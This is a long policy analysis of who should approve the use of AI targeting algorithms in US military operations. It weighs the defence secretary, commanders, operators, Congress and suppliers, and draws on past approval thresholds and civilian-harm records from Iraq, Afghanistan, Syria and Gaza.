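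Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups often distrusted correct advice. The rate of distrust they report may be much too high, because they counted people who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice. They describe selecting trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals suggest that they analysed every easier round with AI advice. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four-ninths of those rounds, there would be about 1,560 such trials, close to the 1,592 the paper reports. If all those rounds were included, someone who was right, received matching advice and kept their answer would count as distrusting the algorithm.

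Another of their results is more directly relevant to senior approval. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of good judgment, since a well-tested system normally deserves more trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and the cadets trusted the adviser more because someone in charge had vouched for it.

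The secretary's approval could affect operators in the same way. If it rested on little evidence, they would become less careful when they needed to be more careful. Kahn and colleagues themselves warn that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case senior leaders would be at fault. Good evidence would not remove the problem, because an earlier review they cite found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

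Serving personnel may also trust algorithms too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong distrust of the algorithm, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations. This is good evidence that soldiers do not simply accept whatever a machine recommends. But people in an experiment know they are being observed and do not have hundreds more targets to review before morning, so the result does not refute reports of hurried approvals in real campaigns.

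*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) is the study closest to senior approvers, but it measures trust in AI rather than approval. It reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers read descriptions of AI for strategic decisions, and the AI's features varied between descriptions. They trusted it more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight.

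These preferences are sensible, but someone can trust the right kind of system and still not notice when it is wrong. Distrust also has drawbacks, such as slower approval of targets, according to the Modern War Institute's account of Lushenko's work.

Kuntz wants the secretary to decide, based on a staff briefing, whether to allow an algorithm in a coming operation. None of these experiments tests that decision. An approving authority can learn something from them about how operators might behave, but not whether a more senior approver would judge better.

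### Combatant commanders and the new command for drones

Combatant commanders are the most obvious alternative to the secretary. They know their region, their plans and the enemy, and they have lawyers and intelligence officers to examine a request. The standing rules already show how the secretary can delegate a reserved power to them and attach conditions.

The drawback of having commanders give the approval is that they would often be approving their own plans. Central Command ran the campaign against Iran, and its own officers reportedly created the outdated coordinates for the school in Minab. A commander under pressure to win a campaign might still refuse a risky algorithm, but would have more reason to accept it than an official responsible for foreign relations.

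Dividing the cases by the kind of risk would make sense. The secretary could approve theatre-wide firing networks and any use that might start or widen a war. For other sensitive uses, in which the main danger is to civilians or friendly troops in the area, the combatant commander could decide and report to the secretary. The nominating system would then need the secretary's approval in a crisis, but not necessarily in every later phase of a long war.

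A new command might eventually supply some of the expertise. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the Pentagon's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department aims to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin the command's initial operations by 1 October. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

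The command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and Vincent mentions no role in approving their use. Its engineers might know better than anyone how a drone's recognition software had performed in an earlier war. But Hegseth wants the command to drive rapid adoption, which would make it a poor judge of whether to hold a drone back. Its staff could write the technical part of an approval request and leave the decision to someone else.

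### The person who fires

Many governments and campaigners care more about who controls each use of force than about who approves an operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. On 24 November 2026 its president, Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

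"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for this demand. Forty-two states supported it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. The United States instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Britain for "appropriate human oversight". Lushenko notes that people often use "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" interchangeably, and that it is unclear how to measure either.

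The person who fires is the last one who can notice a bus beside a missile launcher, and an approval given weeks earlier cannot replace that check. Supporters of human control also argue on moral grounds that a person, not a machine, should decide to kill another person.

Kuntz objects that a person with seconds to decide may have little real control, and a scenario in The Cove illustrates her point. An Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike and has to ask the legal officer, who has 30 seconds to advise, whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies. The strike goes well, but the commander has to improvise the procedure.

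There may also be few colleagues to consult. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in one Army corps, using Maven, achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell in Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Training might help those who remain to judge the software's output, but Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon is taking steps to keep its users sharp.

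Kuntz's objection is a good reason not to rely only on the person who fires, but a weak reason to leave that person out, because the officials who set the conditions for firing can't foresee everything. The two kinds of control also depend on each other. Lushenko quotes a list of what a supervisor needs, including adequate information about the target and the system, a well-tested and predictable system, proper training and the chance to intervene in time. Nobody can test a system or train for it in 90 seconds, so someone must have checked most of these things before the operation if the person who fires is to have meaningful control.

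International law will not soon settle who should give the approval. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. The talks took place under a convention that works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it could block a stronger text.

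Activists accused Russia and the United States of doing so, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to the two countries' opposition. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that others would view it less favourably. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

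Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software like Maven, which recommends targets to people. It would also probably let each country decide which officials must approve a use.

### Congress

Congress has a better claim to democratic authority than the secretary, because voters elect its members. Requiring it to approve each operation would make operations slower and harder to keep secret, although Senator Gillibrand's bill would require a joint resolution for some autonomous weapons. Congress is better suited to deciding in public which uses need approval and who must give it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. Congress could set that minimum in law, and a secretary who preferred speed could not waive it unless the law allowed it.

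Americans for Responsible Innovation complain that Congress is moving more slowly than the Pentagon. Stricter oversight wouldn't necessarily make officers reluctant to use AI. Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval for AI trusted it more in strategic decisions. This doesn't show that requiring such approval would increase trust, since those officers may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

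### The supplier

A company can limit what armed forces do with its AI by writing conditions into the contract. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute about such limits. According to CNAS, the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable models, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned about autonomous weapons that would choose whom to kill and about domestic mass surveillance.

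According to The Cove, an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for an emergency stay. These interim rulings did not settle the dispute.

The Pentagon has a good argument that if Anthropic could restrict how the military uses its software, a private company would in effect be setting military policy. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and they may know nothing about the plans that depend on their product. Commanders also cannot easily plan a campaign around software that its supplier might restrict halfway through.

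Anthropic has a good argument that it may know better than its customer where its model fails, and that companies can normally decline to sell a product for a use they consider dangerous or wrong. The Pentagon's promise to follow the law does not fully answer the company's concern, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does, however, require senior officials to review many such weapons.

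Neither argument makes the supplier a good choice to approve operations. Contract limits usually apply to a kind of use, regardless of whether the operation is in an empty desert or a crowded city. They can also miss important uses. The war with Iran began the day after the executive order, and The Decoder reported that Claude was suggesting targets on the first day. If both accounts are right, ending the contract did not immediately end the military's use of the model. If people approved the targets, Amodei's warning about weapons that choose their own targets would not have covered that use.

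A government can also buy from a less demanding company, so contract limits give civilians little lasting protection. The supplier would be more useful as a source of information. It could tell the approving authority which tasks its model does badly, and the authority could refuse to consider any request that lacks this information.

### Responsibility when several people approve

Approval could involve more than one of these candidates. The secretary could approve an operation, a combatant commander could add conditions, and an operator could approve each strike. Requiring several approvals gives more chances to catch errors, but it can also make it hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake.

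Under the law of command responsibility, officers and civilian leaders can be liable for their subordinates' war crimes. The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but recognises command responsibility as a principle of the law of war. In general, a prosecutor must show that the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know about it, and did not take feasible steps to prevent or punish it.

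Several superiors can be liable for the same crime, so a further approval does not legally reduce anyone's share of the liability, but it can make it much harder to prove what each person knew. Suppose a firing network mistakes a bus full of civilians for a missile launcher. An engineer had warned about buses in a test report, but the summary that reached the secretary left out the warning. The secretary approved the network without knowing about the problem, the combatant commander relied on the secretary's approval, and the operator relied on the commander's.

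An honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, and an algorithm is not a subordinate whom a court can find guilty. If nobody in the chain of command committed a crime, a court cannot convict a superior under command responsibility. The remaining forms of accountability are discipline, dismissal and questions from Congress, which also depend on knowing who decided what.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, whom such inquiries tend to overlook. The paper is about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, and it distinguishes the AI's developers and users from the integrators who fit it into an organisation. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or a user's error. In the bus example, the crucial mistake may have been an integrator's decision about who received the test report.

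Shared approval can also make people less careful. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a fear that personnel will take less care if they can blame the technology for mistakes. They could blame another approver just as easily. Suppose one careful reviewer would catch 80% of wrong targets. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would catch 96%. But if each relaxed because the other was also checking, and caught only half, together they would catch 75%, fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

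Senior approval can make responsibility clearer if the request contains the relevant facts. A secretary who signs a document stating the error rate for buses cannot later claim not to have known it. Some officials might therefore prefer to be told less, so the rules should specify what a request must contain rather than leave that to the staff.

Each approver should also answer a different question. The Cove suggests a similar precaution for single strikes. A second person would have to approve any AI recommendation above a set level of risk, and the unit's procedures would specify that person's rank and role and the longest delay allowed. For a whole operation, the secretary could be responsible for deciding whether the political and escalation risks are acceptable, and the combatant commander for whether conditions still match those in the request. The person who fires would check that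 the target is what the record describes. If a strike then killed the passengers on a bus, investigators would at least know which question each person was meant to answer.

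## What earlier approval thresholds did to speed and civilian harm

No public record shows a defence secretary approving algorithms operation by operation, so nobody can yet measure how well Kuntz's rule would work. But armed forces have long required senior approval for other decisions, such as strikes likely to kill many civilians, and have sometimes returned those decisions to lower-ranking commanders. The results are the closest available evidence, though they are hard to interpret because governments tend to change approval rules at the same time as their aims, commanders or the number of bombs they drop.

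### The 30-civilian limit in Iraq

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners used a computer model to estimate how many civilians an air strike would harm. According to Human Rights Watch, Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly had to authorise any strike with an estimate above 30. In Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*, the former Pentagon targeting analyst Marc Garlasco instead recalls that a strike expected to kill 29 people was not a problem, but one expected to kill 30 had to go to Rumsfeld or President Bush.

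Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air war, said afterwards that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the limit and received approval for all of them, according to Dawn's *US used UN resolutions cover to attack Iraq*. The writer Andrew Cockburn calls the approval "pretty much pro forma". If Rumsfeld had been likely to refuse one request in ten, the chance of 50 approvals in a row would have been about 1 in 200.

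Either he saw almost no reason to refuse, or the weakest proposals never reached him. There is some evidence that planners filtered them out. An official at Central Command told Human Rights Watch that planners had started with more than 11,000 aim points, dropped many and changed the plans for many others to reduce the expected harm. They ended up with 24 to 28 targets that still had high estimates of harm, briefed these all the way up to Bush, and hit 20. This is well below Moseley's figure, perhaps because the list left out targets that emerged during the war. Planners could lower an estimate by attacking at night, changing the angle of attack or setting the fuse so that a bomb exploded underground.

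The limit may therefore have saved lives even though Rumsfeld refused no requests, because it gave planners a reason to redesign a strike before asking for approval. It is unknown how much of this redesigning was due to the limit, since the law of war requires precautions anyway.

The limit also applied to each strike separately. Ten strikes expected to kill 29 people each, or 290 in total, would not have needed the secretary's signature, while a single strike expected to kill 31 would have.

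The process worked worst when planners were in a hurry. The United States launched 50 quickly planned strikes at Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets. The four strikes that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate casualty estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought there was no time. But good estimates might not have helped much, because at most one of the four strikes killed more than 30 civilians.

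The underlying mistake was in locating the leaders. Some of the strikes relied on satellite phone positions accurate only to within 100 metres, an area of about 31,400 square metres. The war began with an attack on a farm near Baghdad where a CIA source had said Saddam Hussein was. The attack caused 15 civilian casualties, and the site turned out to have no bunker. Senior officials who get the same wrong intelligence as everyone else are unlikely to notice the mistake, as with the outdated record of the school in Minab.

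### Waiting for approval in Afghanistan

Target approval in Afghanistan in 2001 was criticised as too slow. *Air Power Against Terror* (Lambeth, 2005), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that better sensors and communications had often cut the time needed to get target data to a weapon from hours or days to less than ten minutes. Crews then had to wait for Central Command's headquarters in Florida to approve the target. The strict rules came from Bush, who wanted to avoid any mistake that could make the campaign look like a war on Afghans or on Islam. Lambeth concludes that many brief opportunities passed while crews waited, and that officers suspected the delays had repeatedly let enemy leaders escape.

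Some of this delay had little to do with the approvers' rank. The headquarters was eight time zones from the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, so the people with authority to approve a target were often asleep when the fighting was heaviest. They had also borrowed their vetting process from the patrols over southern Iraq, a slower operation that had gone on for ten years. A night shift authorised to approve targets could have saved time without delegating approval to a lower level of command.

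Lambeth's account also calls for some caution. He wrote it for Central Command's air force component, which was a party to the dispute over approvals. Nobody can confirm that the leaders who escaped were where officers thought they were, and American forces had little reliable intelligence on moving targets early in the campaign. Strikes on leaders in Iraq two years later give another reason for doubt, because they were much faster and all 50 still missed the people they were meant to kill.

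### Approving a kind of action in advance

Senior officials can avoid much of the delay by approving a class of actions in advance instead of each action separately. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* describes a B-52 strike that took 19 minutes, partly because the controller on the ground already had authority to release strikes on certain kinds of targets, such as tanks, in that location. In the Kosovo war of 1999, more than a dozen countries had a vote on what to bomb, and approving a fixed target took an average of 14 days.

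That is about a thousand times as long, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of the approval rule. A bridge will still be there in two weeks, so planners can wait. The Kosovo campaign also required approval of individual targets and involved many approvers, either of which would have slowed things down.

Offensive cyber operations changed more. Under President Obama's rules, operations outside American networks needed the president's approval. A senior defence official said of the eight to ten years under the old process, "I can count on less than two fingers the number of operations conducted", according to C4ISRNET's *New authorities mean lots of new missions at Cyber Command* (2019). A memorandum in August 2018 let the president delegate what the Pentagon's top lawyer called "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited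 Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Within months Cyber Command had carried out "many more" operations, though officials would not say how many.

The delegation covered a class of actions, so the president set the limits once and officers worked within them. According to a Washington Post report quoted in PJ Media's *White House Authorizes "Offensive Operations" As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018), the military generally no longer needed a lengthy approval process for operations below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic effects. The defence secretary was the lower level of approval in this case, so Kuntz's proposal would still be faster than sending every sensitive use to the White House.

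*CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations* (Chesney, 2019) lists two other changes from about the same time as the memorandum: a new doctrine of constant contact with adversaries and new legal authority from Congress. Cyber Command had also become more experienced. The approval rule probably still explains a good part of the increase, because operations went from at most one in a decade to many in a few months. However, the officials who described the increase had just gained the power to approve operations, which may have biased their accounts.

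No public evidence shows whether the extra operations did any harm. *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, a guest article for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that fears of escalation might be overblown. The Biden administration later reopened the delegation for review, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. Congress waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum.

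The old cyber rules also show that an official's approval rate is a poor measure of how restrictive a threshold is. Commanders in Iraq asked for approval more than 50 times and always got it, but officers in cyber operations may have asked so rarely because they thought the process was hopeless. A secretary who approved every request about AI could look permissive even if the rule was stopping useful systems that nobody had bothered to request.

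### More approvers in the war on Islamic State

Commanders fighting Islamic State sped up the approval of strikes by letting more people give it. At first generals held the authority to order strikes, but they later passed it down to colonels in the command centres in Baghdad and Erbil. This provided enough approvers to make decisions around the clock, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2016 the rules allowed for up to ten civilian casualties in some areas, and the riskiest missions still went to the White House, officials told Military Times (*New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS*, 2016).

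Until December 2016, certain strikes needed the approval of Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign. New rules then let lower-ranking commanders approve them. In March 2017, a building full of civilians collapsed after an American strike in Mosul, and critics blamed the new rules. American commanders rejected this explanation, pointing to Islamic State's use of human shields and suggesting that its fighters might have blown up the building themselves, according to The Washington Times (2017). This one incident is not enough to establish whether the new rules increased civilian harm.

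The Pentagon's law of war manual gives two reasons for sending risky strikes to senior commanders, as The Cipher Brief notes. They usually understand the wider situation better, and they can take additional precautions "with the greater resources under their control". For example, a general who doubts a target can send another drone to look at it, while a junior officer may have to choose between striking and letting the target go. Senior approval is more useful when the approver can improve the plan as well as refuse it.

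### Strikes outside war zones

The strictest American process applied to drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia. In 2011 and 2012, seven decision makers, including the president, had to agree to a strike, according to a leaked study described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and expected civilian casualties had to be minimal. One objection was enough to stop the strike. If each of the seven had independently rejected one proposal in ten, fewer than half of the proposals would have been approved. The real proportion was probably higher, because people reading the same file tend to object to the same things.

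The Obama administration issued standing guidance for counterterrorism strikes in 2013. President Trump loosened the rules in 2017, President Biden restored much of the earlier system, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive loosening it again in February 2025. High-ranking officers may now order strikes without White House approval if the target is already officially designated as terrorist, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes*. Military leaders had complained that the earlier process was too slow for targets that might soon move. For many strikes, the role of officials in Washington is now to decide which groups receive the designation.

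After the 2017 loosening, attacks and reports of civilian casualties rose sharply in places such as Somalia and Yemen, according to The Intercept (2025). Reports of casualties may have risen because each strike became more dangerous or simply because there were more strikes. The administration also wanted a more aggressive campaign, so it might have ordered more attacks even under the old rules. The effect of the 2025 change will be even harder to isolate, because the Pentagon was cutting its programmes for preventing civilian harm at about the same time.

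These rules have changed direction with almost every change of president. A requirement for the secretary's approval of sensitive AI could be just as short-lived if it existed only in the rules of engagement, because the secretary could cancel it as easily as a predecessor had introduced it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) records that Secretary Hegseth complained about "stupid rules of engagement" at a news conference on 2 March 2026.

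### Afghanistan after 2017

The United States also relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. Defence Secretary Jim Mattis told lawmakers he had removed restrictions that "did not allow us to employ the air power fully". According to Mother Jones' *After Trump Loosened the Rules of Engagement, Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan Rose*, air strikes by the United States and its allies killed 154 civilians in 2017, 393 in 2018 and 546 in 2019.

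The political scientist Neta Crawford, writing for the Costs of War Project at Brown University, reported that civilian deaths from airstrikes in Afghanistan rose 330% between 2016 and 2019. This implies about 127 deaths in 2016, so deaths rose only about 21% in the first year and most of the increase came later. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Afghanistan’s Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020* gives an increase of 95% when the comparison is with the previous ten years rather than with 2016. Some accounts give 700 deaths for 2019, apparently because they include strikes by the Afghan Air Force.

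The US military called Crawford's report "one-sided", AFP reported. The rise in civilian deaths has other possible causes. The United States had fewer troops on the ground to check what pilots were about to hit, and wanted to put pressure on the Taliban during peace talks. It dropped more weapons in 2018 and 2019 than in 2011, when its presence in the country peaked, according to a passage from Crawford's report in *Civilian Deaths in Afghanistan Airstrikes Rose 330% From 2016 to 2019*.

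But the number of weapons is not a fully separate explanation, because Mattis had removed the restrictions so that the military could use more air power. Looser rules can increase civilian deaths by making each strike riskier or by allowing more strikes. A better reason for caution is that these changes mostly concerned what forces could attack, so they are weak evidence about who should have the power to lift limits, even though they are good evidence that limits matter.

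### Gaza after October 2023

Within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would risk in a strike and changed who could approve one. An order at 1 p.m. that day let mid-ranking officers strike a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians might die, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. In earlier conflicts the limit was usually zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more, according to Ynetnews.

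According to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, the order allowed officers to attack ordinary fighters at home, among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until they were alone outside. The military also dropped its limit on the total number of civilians it could put at risk in a day. Officers who approved 100 strikes in a day, each endangering the maximum of 20 civilians, could therefore put 2,000 at risk without asking anyone more senior.

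Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, or at least 2,040 deaths in total. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had followed the law, and it blamed Hamas for operating among civilians, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*. The crowded territory and the scale of the bombing would have caused many deaths under the old rules too. Still, the link between the rule and the harm is more direct here than in Afghanistan, because the order specifically permitted a kind of attack that officers previously had to avoid.

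The mid-ranking officers' superiors share the blame. They wrote the order, and the high command approved some strikes that put about 100 civilians at risk, according to Firstpost's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. Senior approval restrains a force only if the senior people want restraint, and in October 2023 they wanted looser limits. Some limits became tighter again from November.

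### Self-defence as a way around review

Talon Anvil was a secret American unit of about 20 people that chose targets in the war on Islamic State. New York Times reporter Dave Philipps estimates in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that it launched 80% to 90% of the strikes. For each planned strike, the unit was supposed to watch the target long enough to check for civilians, then get approval from a commander, who sometimes had a lawyer in the next seat. Strikes in self-defence could skip these steps.

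The system was designed to send strike decisions to a senior officer, but the unit found that the commander too often refused or told it to wait. It then began to label most of its strikes as self-defence, even when the targets were far behind the front line. This allowed the highest-ranking enlisted soldier on duty, often a sergeant first class, to order an attack, according to The Week's summary of *New York Times* reporting.

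In March 2017, for example, Talon Anvil was looking for targets around the Syrian farming village of Karama before an advance by allied forces. It believed one building was an enemy command centre. The drone crew saw no movement and picked up no enemy radios or phones, and the team's impulse was to wait a few hours. Talon Anvil instead ordered a strike with a 500-pound bomb. Women and children stumbled out of the building, and the team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured. When reporters later gave Central Command the date and place, it denied that the strike had happened.

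Larry Lewis, whom the Pentagon hired to study civilian casualties, found in 2018 that the civilian casualty rate in Syria was about ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan and had risen every year. Avoiding review was probably not the only cause. Members of the unit had trained for raids, not for running an air war, and many knew little about the area. They rotated out after about three months, and people who worked with them noticed clusters of bad strikes when a new team arrived. The unit also helped to drive Islamic State out of its territory, which gave commanders a reason not to examine the unit's strikes too closely.

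The same exception applied in Somalia. Biden's rules generally required White House permission for strikes outside Iraq and Syria, but combatant commanders could authorise defensive ones. The United States almost always described its strikes in Somalia as defence of the country's government, according to *Trump Eases Restrictions on Airstrikes, Special Operations Raids*, published by the campaign site Antiwar.com. Many of these strikes may have been genuinely defensive, since the United States was supporting an army at war. But officers have a strong reason to apply that label too broadly when it lets them avoid weeks of review.

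A rule requiring senior approval for AI would create the same temptation to claim self-defence, because reserved measures do not limit self-defence. Someone outside each unit would need to count how often the unit made that claim. If a unit labelled nine in ten uses of an algorithm as defensive, that figure alone would be a good reason to investigate.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Threshold and approver | Reported effect | Other possible causes |
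|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Over about 30 expected civilian casualties: defence secretary | All of 50 or more requests approved; planners dropped or changed many targets | Law of war already required precautions |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Central Command approved targets under the president's strict rules | Missed opportunities; leaders suspected to have escaped | Time zones, poor intelligence, an unsuitable procedure |
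| Outside war zones, after 2017 | Less White House control over single strikes | More attacks and reports of civilian casualties | More aggressive policy |
| Afghanistan, after 2017 | Looser limits on air strikes | Civilian deaths rose from about 127 in 2016 to 546 in 2019 | Fewer ground troops, pressure for peace talks |
| Talon Anvil | Commander's approval, except in self-defence | Most strikes labelled self-defence; high civilian casualty rate | Inexperience, short rotations |
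| Cyber, after 2018 | President delegated a class of operations to the defence secretary | From almost none to "many more" | New law and doctrine, a more experienced force |
| Gaza, after October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilians | At least 136 strikes that each killed 15 or more people | Scale of the bombing, crowded territory |

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Planners can estimate how many people a strike will kill because they can know, at least roughly, the size of the bomb, the type of building and the likely number of people inside. These estimates can be poor; in Gaza, for example, Israeli officers relied on a crude statistical model of the risk to civilians. But officials can still compare an estimate with a limit, and a limit of 30 expected deaths means much the same thing in one city as in another.

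An algorithm's reliability in a coming operation is much harder to express as a number. Suppose a force plans 1,000 strikes on targets chosen by an algorithm, and each strike on a wrong target would kill five civilians. If 0.5% of the targets are wrong, the expected toll from these mistakes is 25, which is below a limit of 30, but at 2% it rises to 100. Even a test with no errors on 300 targets, in the same conditions as the war, could not rule out an error rate of nearly 1%, or almost 50 expected deaths.

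When planners estimate casualties, they also normally assume that they have identified the target correctly. They count the civilians likely to be near an enemy headquarters, but leave out the chance that the headquarters is really a school. Many of the worst mistakes an algorithm could make are misidentifications like this. A limit on expected deaths would not catch them, because the estimate for a wrongly identified building can be very low. Under the rules in Iraq, a strike on the Minab school would not have needed Rumsfeld's approval if the planners had believed the school was an isolated part of a naval base.

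Most of the older thresholds also applied to one strike at a time, so a mistaken approval led to one bad strike. Approving an algorithm for a whole operation is closer to the 2018 cyber delegation, which allows many actions at once. This makes it fast, but a wrong decision can keep doing harm until someone notices the pattern. Human Rights Watch blamed poor damage assessment for the fact that strikes on leaders in Iraq continued through 50 failures. The air force took weeks to carry out those 50 strikes, which would take about 72 minutes at the rate of 1,000 targets a day that Central Command reached over Iran.

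## How much time approval costs

Kuntz's proposal works only if a senior official can judge an algorithm's risk in time. A defence secretary may be able to make one decision about a whole operation during the weeks when officers are planning it, but would not have time to decide on every strike. It is less clear what happens when conditions change during a war or when there is a surprise attack.

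### Reviewing every strike

US Central Command hit 1,000 targets on the first day of its campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes the command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, describing the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By 5 March, the sixth day, the total had passed 2,000, so the pace had probably slowed.

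The pace of strikes was still very fast over the longer run. US forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes with AI assistance in about 38 days, according to Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking three months into the war on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

The military has not published its review times. Assuming a senior officer spent five minutes on each attack, reviewing the first 1,000 would have taken 83 hours and required four reviewers on duty all day and night. At 30 minutes per attack, it would have taken 500 hours and required 21 reviewers.

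Four reviewers would be barely enough, because targets do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrived at random, the reviewers would be busy 87% of the time, and a target would wait about three and a half minutes on average for review. A fifth reviewer would cut that wait to about 40 seconds. A wartime headquarters can find another officer, so this part of the delay is mostly a staffing problem. But the defence secretary cannot personally approve each strike, because the reviews take 83 hours of work a day.

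Much of the reviewing can also happen before the war. Staff nominate and vet deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic targets, such as a commander who emerges from a bunker, appear during the fighting. The United States chose when to start this campaign, so many of the first day's targets were probably deliberate. One officer working six hours a day could review 1,000 such targets in two weeks, spending five minutes on each, though someone would still have to check for recent changes before the strike.

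Senior officers already approve strikes on dynamic targets quickly when they are awake, nearby and expecting the request. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the same panel that a three-star commander usually decides whether to hit a nominated target, and that the process can take "single-digit minutes". He worried more about rubber-stamping when headquarters press their staff to find more and more targets. Feldstein asked whether 70 seconds or a couple of minutes is enough for a meaningful review, and nobody has a well-tested answer.

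### Targets that move

Kuntz calls a target "perishable" if it could soon move and would then be very hard to find again. Mobile missile launchers are often perishable. A military unit still at its base might be too if it is about to move into a civilian area, and waiting could then put more civilians at risk.

If half of the remaining targets disappear every 30 minutes, the share that a force can still find after waiting t minutes is (1/2)^(t/30). After an hour, that share is 25%. The 30-minute figure is another assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

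| Wait for approval | Still there if half leave every 30 minutes | Still there if half leave every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 99.8% | Almost all |
| 5 minutes | 89% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 89% |
| 12 hours | Almost none | 25% |

A short review of fast-moving targets can therefore be worthwhile even when a long one is not. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles as launchers, but 20 of them are lorries. A five-minute review that catches 80% of the mistakes would save 16 lorries, while about nine of the 80 launchers would escape. An hour-long review that catches 90% of the mistakes would save only two more lorries, while 60 launchers would escape.

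Whether that is a good trade depends on what is in the lorries and what the launchers would do next. If the lorries might be school buses and the launchers are out of ammunition, taking an hour could still be right. But no plausible version of this example leaves time for a request to go through the Pentagon's top officials to the secretary. If senior approval is to cover perishable targets, it has to come before anyone finds them.

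### One approval for the whole operation

Seeking approval before an operation does not delay it if the approval arrives before planning ends. Any delay depends as much on when staff send the request as on how long officials in Washington take to answer. Suppose planning takes 20 days and approval takes five. If staff send the request on day 10, the operation starts on time. If they wait until day 18, it starts three days late.

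Preparing the request also takes work, but a single request can cover many strikes. If officials and their staffs spent 200 hours on one request for the Iran campaign, that would be less than a minute for each of the 13,000 strikes.

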